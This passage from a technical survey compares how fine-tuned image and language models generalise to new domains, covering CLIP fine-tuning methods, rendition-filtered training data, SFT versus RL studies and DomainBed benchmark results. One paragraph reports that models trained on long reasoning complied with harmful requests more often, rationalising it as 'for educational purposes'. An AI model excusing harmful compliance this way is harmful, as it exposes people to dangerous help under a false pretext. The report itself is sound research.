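With α = 0 this is the zero-shot network, and with α = 1 the fine-tuned one. As with model soups, the shared starting point makes averaging possible, and the averaged network's outputs are roughly the average of the two networks' outputs. If the zero-shot network scores a sketch of a dog 2 higher for "dog" than for "cat", and the fine-tuned network scores it 1 higher for "cat", the averaged network with α = 0.5 scores it about 0.5 higher for "dog". If the fine-tuned network scores the correct label for an unusual breed 4 higher than a wrong one, and the zero-shot network scores it 1 lower, the averaged network scores it about 1.5 higher. Averaging therefore helps when the network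 that is right has the larger margin. Accuracy on the source data does not show how much robustness a given α preserves.

MIRO (2022) adds a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the network's intermediate features informative about those of the original pretrained network. (Teterwak and colleagues write that MIRO minimises the mutual information between the two, presumably a slip, since that would have the opposite effect.) CLIPood (2023) averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, and its loss uses information from CLIP's text encoder.

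All these methods assume that the pretrained network has something useful to preserve for the target domain. Son and colleagues tested them with less of it. They trained CLIP to make DomainNet images indistinguishable from random noise, while a set of 595,000 captioned images helped it retain its general abilities. The forgetting was only partial: zero-shot accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches, but also from 54.2% to 48.8% on ImageNet. They then fine-tuned this weakened CLIP on ImageNet, with these accuracies in per cent:

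| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 48.8 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 18.2 | 52.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.8 | 58.4 | 34.7 | 15.0 | 52.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 72.9 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 9.4 | 43.0 |
| CLIPood | 69.0 | 58.2 | 35.3 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| MIRO | 74.1 | 62.7 | 35.7 | 7.3 | 33.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with captioned images | 70.6 | 59.7 | 38.5 | 17.6 | 57.5 |
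| CLIP-DCA, with captioned images | 75.1 | 63.9 | 42.2 | 22.9 | 62.2 |

WiSE-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3 to 5 points on the first three sets, but was worse by 6 points on ImageNet-A and 10 on ImageNet-R. MIRO showed the same pattern more strongly. This may be partly because WiSE-FT, MIRO and CLIPood used an added linear classifier in this experiment, whereas ordinary fine-tuning kept CLIP's text encoder and its original kind of loss.

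CLIP-DCA, Son and colleagues' own method, performed best throughout. The fair comparison is with the method in the row above, which also used the captioned images. CLIP-DCA leads it by about 4 to 5 points.

Son and colleagues also fine-tuned the unmodified CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets, ranked by how much their images and class names differ from ImageNet's. The more a dataset differed, the less fine-tuning helped (a correlation of −0.76). On the most distant datasets, every method that trained the whole network did worse than zero-shot CLIP. The best methods there trained only a few parameters and gained just 1 or 2 points.

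### CLIP without sketches and paintings

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested directly whether CLIP's accuracy on artworks depended on having seen artworks in training. They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and used a version with near-duplicates removed, which left about 200 million. They then separated photographs from what they call renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics:

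1. They labelled 19,000 images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The main criterion was texture. An image with fine, realistic texture counts as natural, and one with flat or simplified texture as a rendition.
2. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images to recognise each type.
3. They set the thresholds so strictly that 98% of the validation images accepted as natural, or as renditions, really belonged to that type.
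4. They applied the classifiers to the whole collection and discarded everything uncertain.

This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions. Renditions make up at least 8% of the web images, and about 14% with looser thresholds, compared with about 1% of ImageNet's training set. The test sets also contained images of the wrong type, at least 5% in ImageNet-R and four of DomainNet's domains, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues made cleaned versions.

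They then trained CLIP models from scratch, each on 57 million images. The table shows average percentage accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 13 million photographs replaced with renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 16 million photographs replaced with renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random sample of the web images | 36.99 | 39.58 |

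The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample, but slightly more accurate on photographs. The second row shows that LAION-Natural was not simply a poorer dataset, because putting renditions back restored the accuracy. On most rendition sets, the model trained on photographs scored about 40% as high as one trained on a random sample of the same size, and this ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images.

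An earlier study by some of the same researchers had removed images that closely resembled test images from the training data and found that CLIP still generalised well. The new classifiers show that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so the training data still included the test domain.

Some of CLIP's robustness is still genuine, though. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, the model trained on LAION-Natural had as much effective robustness as models trained on the unfiltered web images. Photographs also helped somewhat with renditions, since training sets with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. For anyone who needs a sketch classifier, it is advisable to include some sketches in the training data.

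These models were small and trained on about a seventh as many images as OpenAI's CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scales because the ratio was so stable, but this is an extrapolation.

### Splitting the benchmarks by alignment

Teterwak and colleagues looked for the same problem in domain generalisation, where a CLIP model trains further on source domains before the test. They searched LAION-400M for the images most similar to those in the usual target domains and found even exact duplicates. Yet an image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data only weakly predicted whether a fine-tuned model would classify it correctly. A better predictor was the alignment score,

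cos(image embedding, embedding of "A photo of a {correct class}"),

which they calculated with the pretrained network before any fine-tuning. It measures how well pretraining has already connected this image with its label. For images with very low scores, accuracy after fine-tuning was sometimes close to zero, and for those with high scores it was nearly perfect.

Teterwak and colleagues used the score to divide PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, five of the datasets in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed test suite. They removed images scoring below 0.15, because too many were mislabelled, and those above 0.4, because they often contained the class name as text. Images from 0.15 to 0.21 form DomainBed-OOP ("out of pretraining"), and those from 0.21 to 0.4 form DomainBed-IP ("in pretraining"). They set the threshold at 0.21, where accuracy began to rise steeply, but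 admit that this choice is somewhat subjective.

All the methods started from the same CLIP model and trained on the complete source domains. The table gives average target accuracy in per cent. The upper bound comes from a model that also trained on images from the target domain.

| Method | In pretraining | Out of pretraining | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
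| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| LP-FT | 72.0 | 47.7 | 66.3 |
| SAGM (seeks flat minima) | 73.2 | 46.9 | 67.3 |
| Training only the attention layers | 78.4 | 51.8 | 72.7 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
| Moving average of weights | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| VL2V-SD (imitates CLIP's own outputs) | 81.6 | 53.7 | 74.9 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| MIRO with SWAD | 83.6 | 55.3 | 77.0 |
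| MIRO with moving average | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Upper bound | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the source domains made CLIP 6 points worse. CORAL did slightly worse still, but averaging weights and staying close to the pretrained network both helped considerably.

CLIPood, the best single method, was 27.6 points less accurate on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones. On the poorly aligned images, it only matched MIRO plus a moving average, a combination of two older methods. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly use pretrained features and do not learn new ones that generalise.

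Their own numbers support a milder conclusion. Compared with zero-shot CLIP, CLIPood gained 9.0 points on the poorly aligned images and 5.7 on the others, so training on the source domains did help with images that CLIP had not learned well. CLIPood closed about a third of the gap to the upper bound on the first group and almost half on the second.

Much of the remaining gap comes from Terra Incognita, a dataset of camera-trap pictures. On its poorly aligned images, CLIPood scored 19.9% against an upper bound of 83.2%, which accounts for about two thirds of its average shortfall. The dataset is hard for these methods even when the images are well aligned, where CLIPood scored 63.5% and the upper bound was 93.4%. On the poorly aligned images of Office-Home, CLIPood beat the upper bound, with 63.9% against 61.9%.

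A low alignment score also does not prove that an image was missing from pretraining. Outside Terra Incognita, poorly aligned images tended to show the object small, for example a car in front of a large historic building. Such images are harder for any model, and even the upper bound is 15 points lower on them. On Office-Home, DINOv2, a network pretrained without text, scored 58.9% on poorly aligned images and 87.4% on well-aligned ones. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this similar drop to similar web data, but hard images would produce it too.

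### Newer vision-language models

More recent systems combine an image encoder with a large language model to answer questions about pictures. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the closed models trained on, so researchers can't pick a domain that was missing. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for objects that such models probably learned poorly. It uses CLIP and BLIP-2, another model that matches images with text, to score each labelled object in everyday photographs and street scenes from existing datasets. An object counts as out-of-distribution for a model if its score is low or another class scores higher. Objects that one of the two models flags form the simple set, and objects that both flag form the hard set.

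The benchmark has about 40,000 image–object pairs. For each one, a system must answer whether the image contains the object and whether it does not contain it, so always answering "yes" earns 50%. These are accuracies in per cent for six of the ten systems:

| System | Ordinary pairs | Simple set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95 | 73.37 | 65.13 |
| Gemini | 91.12 | 71.78 | 63.54 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.73 | 68.65 | 66.26 |
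| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66 | 72.37 | 58.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35 | 64.65 | 68.70 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.79 | 64.54 | 63.22 |

Every system lost more than 20 points on the hard set. Lin and colleagues write that accuracy always fell from the simple set to the hard one, but Qwen2.5-VL did better on the hard set. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set to 73.45% but lowered GPT-4o's on ordinary pairs to 78.13%. Counting was difficult even with ordinary objects. Gemini's counting accuracy was 58.36% on these and fell to 42.82% on the hard set.

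The drop matters for safety, because a driving system that overlooks a partly hidden pedestrian is dangerous whatever the cause. However, it is weak evidence about performance in new domains. Only one object in a picture can have the highest score, so the published rule flags all the others, however familiar they are. The benchmark therefore mostly tests small, odd or secondary objects in ordinary scenes. Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with similar models changed the accuracies by at most about 2 points. This shows that the selection is consistent, but it does not show that the objects were new.

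For open models, Lin and colleagues estimate that matching image–object pairs were rare in the training data. For GPT-4o and Gemini, their only evidence is the drop in accuracy, but accuracy would also drop if the object were hard to see. GPT-4o and most of the open systems date from 2024, and the paper does not specify the version of Gemini, so these results do not show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

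## Language models: supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce its own answers and rewards the good ones. In an influential experiment from 2025, RL improved accuracy on altered versions of a task, while SFT reduced it, in some cases almost to zero. Later experiments reproduced the gap, but several closed it by changing the SFT data or the length of training.

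### What counts as new for a language model

As with closed vision-language models, outsiders rarely know everything that a language model saw in pretraining. Researchers therefore usually call a test out-of-distribution if it differs from the fine-tuning data, whatever the pretraining data contained. The tests in this section change one or more of the following:

| What changes | Fine-tuning data | Test |
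|---|---|---|
| Rule | Jack, queen and king count as 10 | They count as 11, 12 and 13 |
| Answer format | Moves are called "up" and "down" | Moves are called "1" and "2" |
| Difficulty | Puzzles with one box | Puzzles with two boxes on a larger grid |
| Subject | Mathematics | Programming or science |
| Images | Black playing cards | Red playing cards |

The prompt includes any new rule or format, so the change is a covariate shift with respect to the whole prompt. But if a model ignores the rule, the correct answers change for the part of the prompt it does use, as the correct labels do for a classifier that uses only the background of a dog photo.

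*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) recommends small artificial tasks for diagnosis because the researcher knows exactly what changed, which makes overlap with the pretraining data less of a worry. It adds that such tasks do not fully represent open-ended reasoning.

### The card game and the navigation task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used two tasks, each with a text version and a version with images. In GeneralPoints, the model must combine the numbers on four cards into a formula that equals 24. During training, face cards count as 10, so the cards 5, 4, J and 7 have the solution (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. In the test, a jack counts as 11, so the same formula would give 26, and a correct answer is 5 × 4 + 11 − 7.

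In V-IRL, the model follows directions through real streets. It trains with compass directions such as "north" and is tested with relative ones such as "slightly left". Chu and colleagues also changed the images between training and testing, from black cards to red ones and from routes in New York to routes in nine cities.

All the experiments used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. After a first round of SFT, Chu and colleagues continued training from the same checkpoint in two ways, with equal estimated computation:

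- SFT continued on pairs of prompts and expert answers.
- In RL, the model wrote an answer and a program checked it. In the card game, a correct formula earned 5 points, a valid formula with the wrong result −1, and an invalid one −2 or −3. After a mistake, the program described the error and the model could try again, up to a limit of five attempts.

The table gives accuracy on the altered tasks in per cent. For the two changes to the direction words, accuracy is the share of single steps that are correct.

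| Change | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL improved every result and SFT worsened every one, but some of these results are weaker than they look. In the card game, RL's gains under the new rule were only 3 to 3.5 points. With images and new direction words, 45% of single steps were correct, but neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes. The city test has only 18 routes, so its three scores correspond to 3, 2 and 14 routes.

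When the cards were images, SFT also did worse than RL on the training rule. Chu and colleagues tried a range of learning rates, but success did not keep rising past 30% with any of them. SFT's problem in that version was therefore not only generalisation.

RL also generalised better when the model had more attempts at each problem. In the text card game used by Chu and colleagues, RL raised accuracy under the new rule by 0.5 points with one attempt per problem and by 6.0 points with ten.

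### Copying answers and rewarding them

SFT minimises

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability the model gives to each token yₜ of the expert answer, given the prompt x and the tokens before it. RL instead maximises the expected reward of answers that the model itself samples.

The two objectives treat alternative solutions differently. Suppose the expert answer is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4, and the model gives this formula a probability of 60%, the equally correct 4 + (7 − 5) × 10 a probability of 30%, and a wrong formula 10%. For simplicity, each formula is a single choice with its own score, and RL gives a reward of 1 for a correct formula and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the direction and relative size of the average change to each score.

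| Formula | Probability | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 | 60% | +0.40 | +0.06 |
| 4 + (7 − 5) × 10 | 30% | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| Wrong formula | 10% | −0.10 | −0.09 |

SFT lowers the probability of the second formula more than that of the wrong one, because the model currently assigns the second formula a higher probability. Jin and colleagues see this as a reason RL can restore skills that SFT has damaged.

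However, this difference alone cannot explain the results under a new rule. Face cards always counted as 10 during training, so a model could earn every reward without using the stated rule. RL therefore did not require the model to use the rule any more than SFT did.

A more likely explanation is that RL changes the model less, so the model keeps more of its original ability to follow instructions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) supports this. In models trained on mathematics, it found that RL barely changed the internal representations and altered the probabilities of only a few relevant tokens, while SFT changed both much more. Chu and colleagues also started RL from a checkpoint that SFT had already reduced to less than 1% accuracy with the new direction words. RL could not restore the lost accuracy, and the model kept applying the training rule.

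### Why supervised fine-tuning came first

RL needs the model to produce some answers that earn a reward. Without SFT, Llama-3.2 wrote long, rambling responses from which the checking program could not extract a formula, and every RL run that Chu and colleagues tried in the text card game failed. Initial SFT taught the model the required format. They note that DeepSeek-R1's developers, who started from a different model, did not need this step.

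Too much SFT can also be a problem. Jin and colleagues started RL from many SFT checkpoints and found that it restored accuracy under the new rule only when the checkpoint already solved roughly 40% to 80% of the ordinary problems. Outside that range, nearly all the answers earn the same kind of reward, so RL has little to learn from.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed evidence on the usual order of SFT followed by RL. In some experiments with vision-language models, SFT helped weak models but harmed strong ones. Other researchers traced the reported advantage of some more elaborate combinations of the two to software bugs, and found that plain SFT followed by RL did best once the bugs were fixed.

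### Varied instructions and written reasoning

Chu and colleagues blamed SFT itself for the memorisation, because adding examples with mistakes and corrections did not help. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) instead blamed the training prompts, which always stated the same rule.

To test whether models follow a changed rule, researchers put a new rule in the prompt but scored the answers by the old one. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) scored 68% on this "fake" card game, but 0% when answers were scored by the new rule. It could still do the arithmetic, but it ignored the instructions.

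Lin and colleagues then varied the value of the face cards from prompt to prompt in the SFT data and added written reasoning before each answer. The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent.

| Training | Face cards = 10 | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
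| SFT, varied prompts and reasoning | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| RL | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Varied prompts solved most of the problem when face cards counted as 5, but not when they counted as 11 to 13. The original test by Chu and colleagues therefore combines a new rule with larger numbers than any in training. Written reasoning helped with both shifts. SFT with both written reasoning and varied prompts beat RL everywhere except on problems with five cards.

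The other task was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. When arbitrary symbols replaced the names of the moves, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0% after ordinary SFT, 100% after SFT with both changes and 55% after RL.

These results show that SFT does not have to fail, but not that it can replace RL. The written reasoning came from Qwen3-8B models that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same tasks. They also chose each method's checkpoint partly by its scores on the altered tests. The comparison lists no RL model trained with varied prompts. In Sokoban, the Llama model reached only 43% after RL even on ordinary puzzles, so RL may have been poorly tuned there.

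### Training length and learning rate

How well SFT generalises also depends on when training stops. Jin and colleagues repeated the card game experiment with Llama-3.2-11B and tested the model at many checkpoints. Accuracy with the new card values rose early in SFT, then fell while accuracy with the training values kept improving. RL recovered much of the loss but rarely beat the early peak. The pattern was similar after training on general reasoning data. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six tests outside mathematics fell from a peak of 55.3% to 51.1% at the end of SFT, and RL raised it to 54.6%.

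Stopping at the peak would reduce the need for RL, but the ordinary validation loss does not show where the peak is. Finding it requires test data with the new rule, which is not available when the shift is unknown.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the opposite pattern. They trained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning and tested it on other subjects. After one pass through the data, the model had improved little outside mathematics and had become worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, accuracy on several other subjects first fell, then recovered and ended above the starting level.

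Repetition mattered more than the number of training steps. With 640 steps in both cases, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on graduate-level science questions, while one pass over 20,000 problems gave 46.8%.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the two patterns differ because the tests differ. The training data may matter too, because the card game repeats one fixed instruction with short answers, while the mathematics problems vary and come with long reasoning that takes more training to learn.

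The effect of the learning rate is also mixed. The survey cites one study in which smaller rates gave a better balance between familiar and new tasks. Ren and colleagues found that a smaller rate worsened the already poor transfer after one pass. But when they doubled the usual rate and held it constant for 16 passes, accuracy fell broadly, even in mathematics.

### From mathematics to other subjects

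The choice of solutions had a large effect as well. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on several versions of the data, with these accuracies in per cent:

| SFT data | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Model solutions without the long reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
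| Model solutions with the long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on the human solutions worsened every skill in the table, so a study using only these solutions would have concluded that SFT does not generalise. Training on reasoning about a simple number game improved programming and science, probably because it taught habits such as checking results and backing out of dead ends. Model size also mattered, as the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test.

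Training on long reasoning also made the models less safe. They complied with harmful requests more often, first justifying their compliance with phrases such as "for educational purposes". Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of Qwen3-14B's responses to harmful requests, compared with 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with RL on the same problems, with the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, while results on general skills were mixed. They do not claim a general advantage for SFT, because total computation differed and RL is sensitive to how its rewards are designed.

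### Giving both methods the same amount of data

RL usually learns from several answers to each problem, while SFT learns from only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

| What SFT matched | SFT examples | Result on other tasks |
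|---|---|---|
| RL's problems | about 15,000 | Well below RL |
| RL's correct answers | about 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| All of RL's answers, including wrong ones | about 138,000 | About equal to RL |

SFT outperformed RL when 90% of its training answers came from an RL-trained copy of the model and 10% came from the larger Qwen3-14B. This best mixture transfers what RL has learned, so it still requires running RL first. Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data partly to rare solution methods, which small datasets tend to miss.

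Some of the gap they set out to explain may also come from answer formats. One of their SFT models scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 10%. A model that answered in the required format would be very unlikely to score so low. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen2.5-7B model scored 65.7% on the same test after SFT.

### Where the gap remains

RL still outperforms SFT in some recent comparisons. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that RL consistently beat SFT at translating legal texts, and cites a medical study in which RL was 8 points more accurate on unfamiliar questions. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that after training on mathematics, RL preserved a more even range of other skills, though its gains outside mathematics were limited. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalises better in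 vision-language models and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of Chu and colleagues' paper. SFT on short answers with a fixed instruction often destroys a model's ability to follow a new instruction, and RL usually does less damage. With varied prompts, good written reasoning and enough training, SFT matched or beat RL in several tests, although much of the best SFT data came from models trained with RL.

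Chu et al. tested a single model from 2024. The direct comparisons by Lin et al., Jin et al., Ren et al. and Hou et al. used Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with at most 14 billion parameters. Ren et al. also repeated their SFT experiments, but not the RL comparison, on Gemma3-27B and on Granite-4.1-8B, a model from 2026. None of these studies tested the leading proprietary models of 2026. Outsiders could not easily do so, because a fair comparison has to start from a copy of the model made before the developer's own SFT and RL.

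## Which methods win when all are tested alike

Most of the gains reported so far come from tests in which a method's developers chose the network, settings and baseline. When researchers compared the methods under shared rules, the methods' lead over ERM on the standard image datasets usually shrank to about a percentage point or disappeared. Results vary more on other kinds of data, and they depend on how researchers choose the final model.

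### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software test suite, to compare domain generalisation methods under identical conditions. The 2021 conference version covers fourteen methods and seven datasets: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita, DomainNet, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, whose domains contain digits rotated by different angles. On the first five datasets, every method starts from the same ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and uses the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

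For each method and each hidden domain, DomainBed follows the same steps:

1. Split the images of every domain at random into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of a penalty.
3. Train a network with each combination on the large parts of the source domains.
4. Choose one of the 20 networks by a fixed rule.
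5. Measure its accuracy on the large part of the target domain.
6. Repeat everything three times with new settings, new splits and new starting weights.

This required training 58,000 networks. Many earlier papers fixed the settings and repeated only the training, so their error bars left out the luck in finding good settings.

Step 4 is called model selection, and DomainBed offers three rules for it:

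- Source validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on the small parts of the source domains. It assumes that the target resembles the sources.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation hides each source domain in turn, trains on the others and averages the accuracies on the hidden ones. The best settings then train a final network on all the source domains. This assumes that source and target domains come from a common population of domains.
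- Oracle selection picks the network with the highest accuracy on the small part of the target domain. It may look only once per combination of settings, at the end of training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include the oracle for analysis and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods. They also argue that a method is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings, because any rule for choosing them is itself an assumption about the target.

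### Why choosing by target accuracy inflates the result

Suppose a researcher trains on photos, art and cartoons, tests on sketches, and tries two settings (the numbers are invented):

| | Accuracy on held-out source images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 96% | 74% |
| Setting B | 95% | 80% |

A researcher without labelled sketches would choose setting A and get 74%. One who used sketch labels to choose would pick B and report 80%, but domain generalisation assumes those labels are unavailable.

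Chance also favours a method that is tuned with more settings. Suppose that every setting has a true accuracy of 80%, but measuring it on a small test set adds random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 5 measurements then averages 82.3%, the best of 20 averages 83.7% and the best of 100 averages 85.0%. A new method tuned with 100 settings would therefore appear 2.7 points better than an identical baseline tuned with 5. DomainBed prevents this by giving every method the same number of trials and measuring the final accuracy on images not used to select the settings.

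In DomainBed, oracle selection raised ERM's average accuracy from 66.6% to 68.7%. Nearly all of the increase came from Terra Incognita (up 6.9 points) and Colored MNIST (up 6.3 points). On the other five datasets, accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points.

### The scores

The table gives average target accuracy in per cent for five of the fourteen methods, with source validation.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL | DANN |
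|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 65.9 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 43.2 | 47.6 | 46.7 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 38.3 |
| Average | 66.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 67.5 | 66.1 |

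CORAL had the highest average of all fourteen methods, 0.9 points above ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, and they advise practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL. CORAL's 2.2-point lead on Office-Home may still be real, since it is about five times its standard error and CORAL also led there under the other two selection rules. But that lead was only 1.1 points in the first version of their experiment.

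*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* also states that no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule, but its own table shows a gap of 1.8 points. With leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL averaged 65.0% and ERM 63.2%. That rule worked badly for almost every method. ERM's accuracy on Colored MNIST fell to 36.7%, probably because the dataset has only two source domains, so hiding one leaves a single domain for training.

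IRM and group DRO scored 7 to 8 points below ERM on DomainNet. IRM's result has a standard error of 2.8 points, so it depended heavily on which settings were drawn. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain that most methods can match ERM because some settings, such as a penalty close to zero, make them behave like it. Few IRM trials had such a weak penalty, because its strength ranged from 0.1 to 100,000 on a logarithmic scale. Group DRO treated each source domain as a group, which is not its best-known use.

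RSC's published score on PACS was 87.8%, above ERM's 85.5%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC under their own rules, it reached 85.2%.

### When the selection rule decides the winner

Source validation puts some methods at a disadvantage. On Colored MNIST, a strong IRM penalty lowers accuracy on the source domains because it makes the network give up colour, which predicts the source labels well. A rule that looks for the highest source accuracy will therefore reject the very settings that make IRM work. These are the average accuracies over the three possible target domains:

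| Method | Source validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 |
| CORAL | 51.5 | 39.7 | 58.6 |
| V-REx | 51.8 | 36.9 | 67.0 |
| IRM | 52.0 | 40.3 | 67.7 |

With source validation, all fourteen methods scored between 9.8% and 10.5% in the domain where the link between colour and label reverses, which is what a network using only colour would score. With the oracle, IRM and V-REx scored about 9 to 10 points higher than ERM. Both methods can therefore find a better solution on this dataset, but choosing settings by source accuracy does not lead to it.

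Even with oracle selection, IRM's average accuracy over all seven datasets was 1.8 points below ERM's, and its accuracy on DomainNet fell to 28.0%. So the selection rule explains IRM's poor result on coloured digits, but not its results on most of the realistic images.

Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separates four sources of error that a single accuracy figure hides:

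- The network does not fit the source data well enough.
- Its features do not separate the classes in the target domain.
- Its features for the source and target domains do not line up.
- Its final classifier does not carry over from one domain to another.

A strong IRM penalty can make a network fit the source data poorly. On Colored MNIST, the networks selected by validation on source data fit that data well, but they rely on colour, whose correlation with the label reverses in the test data.

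### Stronger baselines

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. In an ablation by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy on the five larger image datasets from 58.0% to 63.3%. (They report a smaller gain because their average includes two datasets of digits, for which the network stayed the same.) With ResNet-50, their data augmentation added 0.8 points on average, though it added 4.6 on Terra Incognita. They suspect that among networks pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet accuracy is the main influence on target accuracy.

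This makes older comparisons hard to interpret. If a new method uses ResNet-50 and its baseline uses ResNet-18, the larger network alone could produce a lead of several points.

Teterwak and colleagues extended the ERM baseline with ERM++. It first warms up the classifier, then fine-tunes the network in a controlled way and averages its parameters (summarised in Napoli and Borin, 2026, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*). Its developers claim that it beat both earlier ERM baselines and all recent leading methods on DomainBed (quoted in Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*).

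If that claim is right, careful training can achieve what special objectives were supposed to. But ERM++'s warm-up resembles the first stage of LP-FT, and its averaging resembles SWAD. A win for ERM++ is therefore partly a win for methods that other papers count as alternatives to ERM, even though ERM++ keeps plain ERM's training objective.

### Labels the network saw before the test

DomainBed starts every method from the same network, pretrained on labelled ImageNet photos. Yu and colleagues tested how much this pretraining helps by comparing two ways of training with ERM. One updates only the last layer, so it relies almost entirely on the pretrained features. The other fine-tunes the whole network on the source domains. The table gives target accuracy for a ResNet-50 in per cent. MoCo-v2 is a pretraining method that uses images without class labels.

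| Pretraining | Target | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled ImageNet | PACS, photos | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| Labelled ImageNet | PACS, cartoons | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| Labelled ImageNet | PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| Labelled ImageNet | Office-Home, average | 67.9 | 65.5 |
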